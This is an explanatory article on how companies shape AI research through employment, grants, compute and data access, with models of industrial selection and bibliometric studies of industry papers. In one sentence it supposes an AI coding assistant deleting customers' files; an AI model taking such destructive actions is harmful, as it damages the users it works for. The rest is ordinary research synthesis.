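# Corporate influence on AI research and the public scientific assessments meant to balance it

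## Who pays for AI research, who owns the computers, and what a scientific assessment is

Corporate influence on artificial intelligence (AI) research is the effect companies have on what the field studies, through the people they employ, the grants they give, the computers they own, and the models and data they control. Most of the discussion concerns Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia, and the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies may influence the field's research agenda, meaning the questions researchers work on and how much effort each gets. The agenda also affects governments, which can only consult studies that somebody chose to do when they write rules for AI. Governments have also begun to sponsor scientific assessments, which are expert reviews of existing research written for policymakers, and two of these now cover AI.

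### From the Pentagon to the company laboratory

Companies have been involved in AI research since the field began. The field got its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the four people who proposed it included Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and the firms paid their own researchers. IBM then became less interested. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of US government support for computing, says that an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI around 1960. The US military was a larger source of money. The Air Force paid for Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful piece of AI, and from the 1960s through the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA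 (later DARPA), supplied most of the American funding for the field.

The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA's early grants went to a few well-connected groups, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or promised deliverables. In 1973, Congress barred the agency from funding work with no direct military use.

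The neural network, the technique behind today's systems, was revived mostly outside those favoured laboratories, in university groups such as Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto. Companies took it up early for particular jobs. Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits, and in 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months at Microsoft to match the performance of a speech transcription system that the company had worked on for over a decade. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Hinton's group ran on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, dates the rush of investment from successes like this one. The method worked best with large amounts of data and computing power, and companies had more of both.

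Researchers and money also moved to industry. By 2023 about 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier, according to *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood's summary of a *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. US civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the public figure excludes defence. By 2024 companies produced 90% of notable new models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which takes the figure from the AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field.

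A large industrial share of research is not necessarily a problem. Thompson compares AI with drug research, where universities and firms each do about half the work. Academics can afford to look for new drug targets, and companies pay for the clinical trials. He thinks AI research is harder to divide this way, because the next version of a system like ChatGPT builds on the whole of the previous one, which the company owns.

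### Four channels

The most direct way for a company to affect research is to employ the researcher. The company then chooses the projects and usually decides whether to make the results public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Over time, hiring researchers away from universities also leaves fewer people there to train the next generation. Eastwood reports that industry hiring has risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of academic research faculty has stayed roughly flat.

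Companies also pay people they do not employ, through grants, fellowships and gifts. This money makes up roughly 5% of university research funding in the United States, according to a federal survey cited in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023). That figure covers every discipline, so it is a weak guide to AI.

A third channel is compute, meaning the specialised chips, and time on them, that researchers need to train, run and study AI models. The form of the gift may matter more than its size, because a donated chip runs any model the researcher likes, whereas a credit for a company's cloud service works only on that company's platform. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to work with an open-weight model, one whose trained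 parameters anybody can download. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time, from companies or public bodies, were 1.1 points more likely to do so. The finding on credits is fragile, because it rests on 940 papers and the gap shrank to 1.1 points, no longer statistically significant, in an analysis limited to papers with complete country data.

Companies also control access to their models and data. An outside researcher can send questions to a closed model through the developer's interface but cannot inspect it, or run it again after the company withdraws it. Companies decide whether to share data about how people use their products, and they can stop sharing it. Meta, for example, shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to study its platforms. This creates an information asymmetry, in which developers know things about their systems that outsiders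 cannot learn.

All four channels also have benefits. Meta developed PyTorch and Google developed TensorFlow, free software that academics widely use for their own machine learning research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticize the companies severely but do not want universities cut off from industry, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get. The existence of a channel is therefore not by itself evidence that it has caused harm, or even that it has changed the research agenda.

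### The agenda nobody can observe

Corporate influence is the difference between what researchers study and what they would have studied without a company's money, compute or control. We can observe only the research that was done, not the papers that researchers would have written in a field without Google.

Suppose a professor has spent ten years making neural networks run faster on cheap chips. A phone maker that cares about this topic more than any other gives her a large grant with no conditions, and she continues the same work. Has the grant changed the research agenda?

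The grant has not changed her own choice of questions. But it pays for four doctoral students, and without it two of them would have joined a colleague who studies whether such networks treat people fairly. The field has therefore moved toward speed and a little away from fairness, although neither professor changed a research question. Suppose instead that she would otherwise have won a public grant for the same work. The company's money frees that grant for the next applicant on the list, and if that applicant studies fairness, the phone maker has unintentionally funded more research on fairness. The award and the acknowledgment in her paper are the same in both cases. The effect on the field depends on what the students and the public funder would have done without the award, which no database of papers records.

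Economists call a change in what the recipient does a treatment effect, and a change in who gets the money a selection effect. There is some reason to expect selection to matter more. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to funding for particular topics, and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to shift a scientist's topic even slightly. Myers and Tham asked a representative sample of American professors how a hypothetical grant, of randomly varied size and length, would change their research strategy. Realistic changes to the grant, of 15 to 30%, shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They conclude that the design of a grant affects who seeks it more than what the winners do. Neither study concerns AI companies, and the survey did not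 vary the source of the money. But if the results apply to company funding, anyone looking for professors who switched topics after taking it will find few, and could wrongly conclude that the money had no effect.

The other obvious methods also have flaws. Researchers can be asked about outside influences on their choices, but they may not notice them, as Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of the biomedical agenda. Counting papers with direct company ties misses a university group that takes no company money but picks up the topics of a partner that does, and it includes in full the professor who would have done the same work anyway. Comparing funded papers with unfunded ones cannot show that funding caused the differences, because funding is not assigned at random. Trišović and Sivaloganathan present their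 results as associations for this reason.

Companies and universities may also just be reacting to the same discovery. University researchers revived neural networks, and after AlexNet many academics would probably have taken them up whatever Google did. On its own, the growth in neural network papers since 2012 is therefore poor evidence of company influence.

Historians still argue over whether Pentagon money steered early AI. Paul Edwards held that ARPA drew the field into a larger military project. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as clever people who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. If companies stopped funding AI research today, another funder's priorities, perhaps an army's or a science ministry's, would fill part of the gap, so any estimate of corporate influence depends on which alternative one has in mind.

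### Influence, capture and fraud

"Influence" is a neutral term in this sense, since a company could move a field toward a better question, but "capture" is an accusation. It means influence so strong that a body meant to serve the public serves the company's interest instead. The word fits organisations with a public job, such as a regulator, a government testing institute or an expert panel. A research agenda could tilt heavily toward company interests even while all of those bodies did their jobs properly.

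Influence and capture can both occur without fraud (invented or falsified results). *The Science for Profit Model*, a study of how corporations across industries affect science, describes research that may use sound methods but is certain to produce results that are safe for the funder because of the topic it studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Coca-Cola, which funded extensive research on the link between obesity and a sedentary lifestyle. Even if every one of those papers were correct, the literature as a whole could still draw attention away from sugar.

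A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. A declared conflict is a reason to read the work more carefully, but it proves nothing about the work itself. Technology researchers are lax about declaring conflicts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors reported company funding but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attributed this to the field's norms rather than to concealment.

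### What a scientific assessment does

The familiar model of a scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up in 1988. According to a fact sheet on how the panel works (IPCC, 2024), hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports, thousands of other experts review the drafts, and 195 member governments take the major decisions. The authors use a fixed vocabulary to state how certain each finding is. The Sixth Assessment Report cited more than 66,000 sources, according to a companion fact sheet (IPCC, 2024). Sources can include industry reports, but authors who rely on material from outside scientific journals have a special responsibility to check its quality.

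The IPCC does not run climate models or take measurements. When an experiment is missing, an assessment panel can only note the gap, while a laboratory could do the experiment and a funder could pay for it. The IPCC also cannot set rules as a regulator can. It discusses the implications of different policies and leaves the choice to governments.

An assessment therefore depends on which questions the field has studied. The panel can point out any questions that company priorities have left unstudied, and it can give less weight to evidence from interested parties, but it has no findings of its own to add. This may be a bigger problem for technology than for climate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the situation in technology to one where only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep the data private.

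The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two assessments that cover AI. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), reviews the emerging risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. It makes no policy recommendations.

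The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with a mandate that covers both the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. This panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 and a first thematic brief on 21 September, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026).

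### What each kind of evidence can establish

Because we can't observe what researchers would have studied without company money, arguments about company influence rely on several kinds of evidence, each with different limits. A formal model derives consequences from assumptions about scientists and funders. It can show that a company could shift a field's conclusions even if every scientist in it stayed honest, but not that any company has done so. Counts of papers, citations, grants and chips cover much more of the field and reveal patterns, such as company-funded papers clustering on certain topics. These patterns don't establish that the funding changed anyone's research, since a professor with a grant from a phone maker would be in that cluster either way.

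A documented case, such as a dismissal or a leaked memo, can show who stopped a piece of research and how. But nobody knows how many similar cases stay hidden, or whether the reported ones are typical. The evidence on the assessments is mostly documents, including founding resolutions, author lists, disclosure rules and reference lists. Readers can work out from these who wrote an assessment, who reviewed it and whose studies it relies on. Unless the organisers publish the review comments, it is much harder to find out what the reviewers objected to and how the authors responded.

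## Models of how funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

A company can change what a field concludes without changing any scientist's work, by paying for more of the research it already likes. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes this mechanism, called industrial selection, using a case from cardiology and a computer model.

### Industrial selection

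People whose heartbeat becomes irregular during a heart attack are more likely to die early, so in the late 1970s some cardiologists expected that drugs which suppressed irregular beats would save lives. They disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The drug companies turned to Morganroth and Winkle, and researchers with their outlook got generous funding and published prolifically. Morganroth also chaired a company-convened conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. Measuring irregular beats slowly became the default, even for researchers without company money. Then in 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' odds of dying. By one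 estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as in 1978, so it is hard to argue that the money changed his mind. Several company-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers. Winkle changed his mind after he noticed potentially deadly side effects. He began testing more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. They could pay another researcher instead, so they didn't need him to alter a result.

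Holman and Bruner built their model to rule out the objection that the money must have biased the cardiologists unconsciously, so funding in the model has no direct effect on anyone's beliefs. Twenty simulated scientists choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding is the better choice, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. In each round, every scientist tries the option they think is better on 50 to 100 patients. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

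The scientists' methods differ, and some are kinder to the drug than others. One scientist's way of measuring success might show the drug working 42% of the time, and another's 51%. The model draws these rates from a normal distribution around the true rate, and the variance of the distribution represents how much methods differ across the field. The company then funds scientist *i* if

*p*ᵢ > *p* + *T*,

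where *p*ᵢ is the drug's success rate under that scientist's method, *p* is the true rate of 0.45, and *T* is a threshold. With *T* at 0.03, anybody whose method puts the drug above 48% gets money. The money pays for *F* extra trials per round. Holman and Bruner tried 20, which adds about a quarter to a typical scientist's output, and 100, which more than doubles it.

Scientists occasionally leave, and newcomers replace them. A newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies the method of an existing scientist. The chance of copying a given scientist is proportional to that scientist's output, to reflect that productive laboratories train more students. Funding therefore adds data from flattering methods now and more people who use those methods later.

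In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. When everyone used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had no basis for choosing some researchers over others. Differences in method also caused errors without a company, so the funding worsened an existing weakness.

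The simulated scientists are perfectly honest, but they take each other's data at face value. Real cardiologists didn't always do this. Lown warned in 1979 that common drugs of this kind could threaten survival, but the heartbeat measure spread anyway.

### The arithmetic of a subsidy

The same process works in a much simpler case. Suppose half of a field uses method A, which finds harm in 60% of studies, and half uses method B, which finds harm in 20%. Everyone is equally productive at first, so 40% of all studies find harm. A company then doubles the output of everyone who uses B. Each new generation of researchers replaces the last and copies methods in proportion to their output.

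| Generation | B's share of researchers | B's share of studies | Studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 40% |
| First with the subsidy | 1/2 | 2/3 | 33% |
| Second | 2/3 | 4/5 | 28% |
| Third | 4/5 | 8/9 | 24% |

The ratio of B studies to A studies doubles each generation, and the share of studies that find harm drifts down towards 20%, even though nobody has changed a result or switched methods. If the company stopped paying after the third generation, that share would stay at 24%, because the next generation would still copy the studies it saw and eight-ninths of its studies would use B.

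This example doesn't show which method is right. Method A might be oversensitive, in which case the company has improved the field. Holman and Bruner assume that the company's favoured conclusion is false, which was true of the heart drugs but won't be true of every conclusion a company favours.

Suppose the company gives compute instead of money. Method A is a study that follows a few hundred users of an AI model for a year, and method B is an automated test that puts thousands of questions to the model. The company offers the same cloud credit to every researcher in the field. Researchers who use B double their output, while those who use A have little use for the credit because their main expense is interviewers. The table comes out the same, but this time the company hasn't selected anybody. It doesn't need to know who uses which method, and it may believe that it is supporting the whole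 field equally. A cash grant of the same value would have let the researchers who use A hire more interviewers.

### Selective sharing

Industrial selection changes which studies exist. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) instead models a company that only chooses which existing studies to publicise. The tobacco industry did this in 1954, when its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking.

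In their simulation, scientists compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Policymakers do no experiments. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that happens to favour the old treatment and nothing else.

Chance supplies the propagandist with material. If each study covers ten patients, the new treatment will succeed in fewer than five of them about 26% of the time, so twenty scientists testing it will produce about five misleading studies per round. With 100 patients per study the rate is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Weatherall and colleagues describe the average effect on a policymaker's confidence in the better treatment, *B*, as a tug of war:

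*B*(next round) = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × *B*(this round).

The scientists' factor, *Y*ₛ, is always above 1, and the propagandist's, *Y*ₚ, is always below 1. When their product is below 1, the policymakers grow more confident in the wrong treatment while the scientists converge on the right one.

The propagandist is most effective when the true difference is small, studies are small, and policymakers consult few scientists. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number, a bigger field mostly gives the propagandist more misleading results to share.

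A company could also run its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the company could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed. A single study of all 1,000, by contrast, would almost certainly favour the new treatment. But Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it is cheap and the research has no visible tie to the company.

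The obvious defence is to read all the studies, as a scientific assessment tries to do, but an assessment has to avoid accidentally skewing the evidence as a propagandist would. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw every result. The researchers note that literature reviews select evidence too.

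Reading every study does not protect a panel against industrial selection. A panel that read all the studies in the last row of the table would correctly report that 24% found harm. It would notice a problem only if it sorted the studies by method and asked why two methods produced such different results.

### Seven mechanisms, and whether they apply to AI

Bak-Coleman and colleagues list selective funding among the ways technology companies can shape research. The others are burying internal findings, selective publishing, design bias, distraction, blocking outside researchers, and giving access only to chosen researchers. Nearly all of their evidence comes from social media, much of it from Meta.

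A company that studies its own product can bury the bad findings and publish the good ones. Meta's researchers have published papers arguing that Facebook helps people after a bereavement and mobilises voters, which may well be true. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Meta reports a measure that failed or made things worse, although it has presumably tried some. The same should apply to AI companies, which also study their products in private and decide what to release. But the evidence offered for AI is thin, consisting of a few examples of companies promoting benefits, such as better crop yields and medical diagnoses, and one disputed dismissal at Google.

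Design bias means choosing a study design that makes the preferred answer more likely. One such choice is the threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers must decide how low it has to be to count as significant. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. In studies that credited the platform with raising voter turnout, they used the conventional 0.05. Later, Meta and a group of academics studied possible harms around the 2020 US election. They found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people withdrew from the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Because they had tested many outcomes, they applied a correction that raised the p-value to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. The uncorrected result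 would have been significant under either threshold used in the studies of benefits.

The correction was good practice, because somebody who tests twenty outcomes should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by luck. The well-being study and the election study also had different authors and came out more than a decade apart. Comparing them is therefore weak evidence that anybody picked a rule to hide an effect, though it does show how much the rule matters.

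AI tests offer at least as much freedom. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 200 attempts, a test of 20 attempts will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a test of 1,000 will almost always find it. A company can also try several designs in private and publish one, and outsiders who see only that design can't tell that the company tried others.

Selective funding can work in any field where methods differ, so it can work in AI wherever researchers disagree about how to measure something. Distraction is closely related but works through the choice of topic, as with Coca-Cola's research on sedentary lifestyles. Freeborn and O'Connor argue in *Industrial Distraction* (2024) that accurate research of this kind can mislead even rational readers by changing their beliefs about what causes what.

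One worry about social media companies is that they draw researchers' attention to what users do and away from how platforms work. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that papers with company ties were over-represented in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics. They could not tell whether the companies had changed scientists' priorities or picked scientists who already had those priorities. An AI company could similarly fund research on how people should check a chatbot's answers, while nobody funds research on why the answers are wrong. This kind of distraction is hard to object to because both topics are useful.

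Companies can block outside researchers less fully in AI than in social media. For much of the past decade, social media companies gave independent researchers no tools for directly probing their algorithms. Outsiders can do much more with AI because they can examine the internals of open-weight models and query closed ones. But AI companies can withhold records of how people use their products just as completely as Meta can. Blocking should therefore harm research on everyday use of AI more than research on how models behave in tests.

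Companies can also give access only to the researchers they choose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which the two academic leads already had ties to Meta, and the company had to approve every experimental design. They use the term "performative collaboration" for work that mainly serves the company's practical goals, such as good publicity. AI companies could do the same with their usage records, and other researchers would then have no data to check the chosen academics' published findings.

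### Misdirection without a motive

In most of these mechanisms, the company wants people to reach a particular conclusion. In *Distorted Innovation*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) argues that profit can send innovation in a bad direction even when no company wants this. He still accepts that competing companies and scientists are best placed to try out new methods, and he cites many failed government attempts to pick winning technologies.

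Companies can put too much or too little effort into a technology when its profit differs from its value to society. Fossil fuel technology looks too attractive because the harm from its emissions falls on other people. Cures seem to sell at higher markups than prevention, so medical companies put too much effort into them. Acemoglu suggests that companies also automate too much, because labour market imperfections make a worker cost an employer more than the work costs society.

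An early lead can also grow. In the basic version of his model, the number of new technologies in a sector is

*N* = *η* × *S*^(1/(1−*δ*)),

where *S* is the number of scientists in the sector, *η* is their basic productivity, and *δ* measures how much they benefit from each other's work. If *δ* is zero, doubling the number of scientists doubles the output. If *δ* is 0.5, doubling the number quadruples it. In the version of the model that runs over time, past advances in a sector make further advances there easier. The popular line of research then really is more productive, and a scientist who joins it is making a sensible choice.

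Acemoglu suggests that AI research may focus too much on matching human performance, which favours automation over tools that help workers. He attributes this partly to researchers, who find such work exciting and good for their reputations, so corporate influence may not be the only cause. He also admits that it is hard to tell objectively whether a research community's enthusiasm is a fad. His rough estimates of the losses cover industrial automation, health care and energy, but not AI research.

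Still, the argument about profit applies fairly directly to a field that relies on companies for money. A company has little reason to pay for research that mostly benefits people who aren't its customers, such as a study of how image generators affect illustrators' incomes. It may leave such a study unfunded without any wish to hide the answer.

### Rival funders, replication and the search for faults

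In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows exactly how each scientist's method will perform, which no real funder does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption produced the result, so they built a model without it. Their company starts without this knowledge, funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those who give it favourable results. The company could still disrupt the consensus, although they had expected the bias to shrink, and when methods varied a lot it could push the field to the wrong conclusion. However, their company can afford to fund every scientist at once, which makes it easier to bias the field.

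Other funders can weaken the effect, depending on how they choose whom to fund. In the example with methods A and B, a public agency that doubled the output of A users would cancel the subsidy, and 40% of studies would still find harm. An agency that rewarded productivity would instead strengthen the subsidy's effect, because B users already produce more and would win the public grants as well. If the agency doubled their output again, B's share of researchers would go from 1/2 to 4/5 to 16/17.

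In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder that supported the most productive scientists made the field less accurate. The field became more accurate when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that such a funder would have to know who takes company money, and disclosure is poor. They modelled random funding instead, which weakened the company's influence without removing it. They suggest lotteries among proposals that have already passed a quality check, but want more modelling before anyone adopts them.

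Competition between companies may help too, since an AI developer would gladly pay for a method that exposes faults in a rival's model. But developers have much less reason to oppose each other when they share an interest, as they do on whether AI products in general need stricter rules.

Replication works well against selective sharing, because lucky results tend to disappear when somebody repeats the study. It does much less against industrial selection. A second team that measured heartbeats would have confirmed the first team's findings, and researchers discovered the error only when they counted deaths. Replication is also harder when the company owns the system. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals routinely waive ethical review for experiments that companies run on their own users, so a university researcher, who does need approval, may be unable to repeat them.

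The best argument against suspicion of company research is that companies need to know what is wrong with their products. An AI company whose coding assistant deletes customers' files will want to find out why before it loses those customers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that companies are often the best placed to detect harm and have strong reasons to deal with it early. The argument is weaker when a fault has no profitable fix. ExxonMobil's scientists made accurate forecasts of global warming from the late 1970s, but the company kept its findings to itself. Company research is therefore probably most reliable on faults that customers would notice and that the company can afford to repair.

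### From the models to AI

Weatherall and colleagues think their model describes a process that could realistically occur, and that probably did occur in the case of tobacco. The claim about tobacco relies on internal industry documents, which lawsuits brought to light in the 1990s, because the model alone could not support it.

Applying industrial selection to AI would require evidence on several things that the models assume, including how much methods differ, whether companies choose researchers by method, and how closely students copy the most productive laboratories. Much AI research also has a different aim from a drug trial. The simulated scientists choose between two options, one of which is better, while many AI researchers are trying to build something that works. A method can spread among them because it works, as neural networks did after 2012.

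To distinguish industrial selection from the spread of a better method, an investigator would need to know which methods researchers used before the first company grants and what happened to rejected applicants.

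## Counts of papers, citations and financial ties

Researchers who measure company involvement in AI research usually count either industry-affiliated papers, which have an author who works for a company, or industry-funded papers, whose authors report receiving company money, wherever they work. Published figures for company involvement range from under a tenth to over four-fifths, mostly because researchers counted different things.

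### Company authors

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, whose *Science* paper documented the move of new doctorates into industry, also counted papers and models. According to Eastwood's summary, papers with industry co-authors nearly doubled after 2000. Company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and companies built the largest models of a given year 96% of the time. They also produced 91% of the leading benchmarks, which the field uses to measure progress. Ahmed worried that young researchers would follow industry's lead if its benchmarks won out, though the team had not measured this effect.

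In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) focused on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They searched 78,187 papers in the field's main archive, the ACL Anthology, for authors at the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. It rose fastest at the prestigious conferences, including EMNLP, where it went from 3% to about a quarter in a decade.

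Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, used the same archive as Abdalla and colleagues but got 36% for 2022, more than twice as much. They counted authors at any for-profit company, including start-ups and private firms such as OpenAI, which a list of large publicly traded companies leaves out. Their set of 58,687 papers was also somewhat different. Abdalla and colleagues warn that their own software missed some affiliations. When they looked up a sample of authors from the 2022 ACL conference by hand, 30% worked in industry.

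About nine in ten of the 16,226 industry-affiliated papers that Bosten and Kleinberg found also had an author outside industry. A rise in the number of company authors therefore mostly reflects more collaborations, and the count can't show whether the company or the university chose the research question.

### Papers that thank a company

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied who funded papers rather than their authors' affiliations. They used Scopus, a publication database that extracts funders' names from papers' acknowledgements. To collect as many names as possible, they started with papers from ten leading conferences, two in each of five branches of AI, and followed citations to and from those papers for two steps, which gave them 78,333 funders' names.

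One person then went through the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times and marked every funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company. This gave 382 names, which the team reduced to 216 by merging variants such as "Microsoft Azure" and "Microsoft Research". Software searched the remaining 74,000 or so names for near matches to the 216 and found another 2,754. The study therefore covers any company that funds research often enough to make the list, despite the "Big Tech" in its title, but it would probably miss a small firm that paid for three papers.

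Among the 49,811 conference papers, the share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016, peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Governments and non-profit organisations funded about half of all the papers.

All three studies have a figure for 2022:

| Study | Papers | What counts as company involvement | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences | The acknowledgements name a company as funder | 9% |
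| Abdalla and colleagues | Language research | An author works at one of the 100 largest listed technology companies | 14% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language research | An author works at any for-profit company | 36% |

The 9% and the 36% differ in more than strictness. Google's researchers write papers on salary and may have no grant to acknowledge, in which case their papers count as unfunded. The "unfunded" group in this study therefore probably includes both academics who had no grant and researchers at some of the world's best-equipped laboratories.

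It is also unclear whether company funding really fell after 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies now publish more of their work outside conferences, as Meta did with the technical report on its LLaMA model. Researchers have also been moving between conferences. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language researchers and compared 2015–2020 with 2021–2026. The share of their papers in the main programmes of the language conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points. Most of that share moved to a newer, less selective tier of the same conferences, but general machine learning conferences gained 8.6 points. Gnewuch and Ruas's ten conferences do not include NeurIPS, one of the largest of these, because Scopus did not cover it, so they would not have counted a company-funded paper that went to NeurIPS instead of ACL.

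Newer counts of authors suggest a plateau more than a decline. The share Bosten and Kleinberg measured was still above one third in 2024, two years after its peak. But all these studies cover a small and prestigious part of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Conferences published less than a quarter of the 2024 total.

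### Citations to company-funded papers

Industry-funded papers get more citations than others. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. The means were 304, 171 and 49. The period these figures cover is unclear, because the study gives the same total of 49,811 papers both for 1998–2022 and for the last five years.

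The abstract leads with a different comparison, that 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, against 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. This comparison is misleading because each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 publicly funded papers, so a publicly funded paper needed 893 citations to count as highly cited, while an industry-funded paper needed only 570. A larger group therefore gets a lower percentage even if its papers are cited just as often. The contrast with unfunded papers holds up better, since they had the lowest threshold, 380 citations, and still only 2% reached it.

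Gnewuch and Ruas also report a weak correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. But the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%, so funding type leaves nearly all the variation in citations unexplained.

Part of the difference in median citations may come from where the papers appeared, which the comparison does not adjust for. Jurgens matched similar natural language processing papers and estimated that appearing at a general machine learning conference instead of a language conference increases a paper's citations by 75 to 118%.

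To see whether AI researchers favour company-funded work, Gnewuch and Ruas devised the Citation Preference Ratio (CPR). It divides the citations that a type of paper receives by the number it would receive if citations simply followed the number of papers:

CPR = *c* / (*C* × *n*/*N*),

where *c* is the number of citations to papers with that type of funding, *C* is the number of citations to all papers, *n* is the number of papers with that type of funding, and *N* is the number of all papers. A value above 1 means that researchers cite the type more than its numbers predict.

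Suppose a field has 100 papers, ten of them industry-funded, and researchers cite these papers 1,000 times in total. With no preference for industry-funded papers, the ten would receive 100 citations. If they receive 150, the CPR is 1.5. But suppose one of the ten introduced a free software tool that everybody uses and collected 60 of the 150. The other nine then received 90, exactly what they would receive with no preference. This could easily happen, since many people who use a tool such as Meta's PyTorch cite the paper that introduced it. Gnewuch and Ruas mention PyTorch as one reason for the pattern.

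By this measure, the preference for industry-funded papers is recent. Their CPR passed 1 in 2021, and papers with no acknowledged funding scored higher until 2022.

### Insularity and recency

The claim that company-funded research is insular needs more care. Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of citations that industry-funded papers give to other industry-funded papers, subtracted the average share that papers of all three funding types give to industry-funded papers, and found a difference of 2 percentage points. That would be the result if, for example, industry-funded papers gave each other 15% of their citations and the other two types each gave them 12%, for an average of 13%.

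However, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each favoured work with their own type of funding by more than that. Industry-funded papers were the least insular of the three on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with the "greater insularity" in the study's title. They were not drawing apart from the rest of the field either. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references that went to industry-funded work grew by 41% in industry-funded papers and by 44% in publicly funded ones. The growth in publicly funded papers is arguably a bigger change for the research agenda than an echo chamber would be, because it means that academics with public money were increasingly building on work that companies had paid for.

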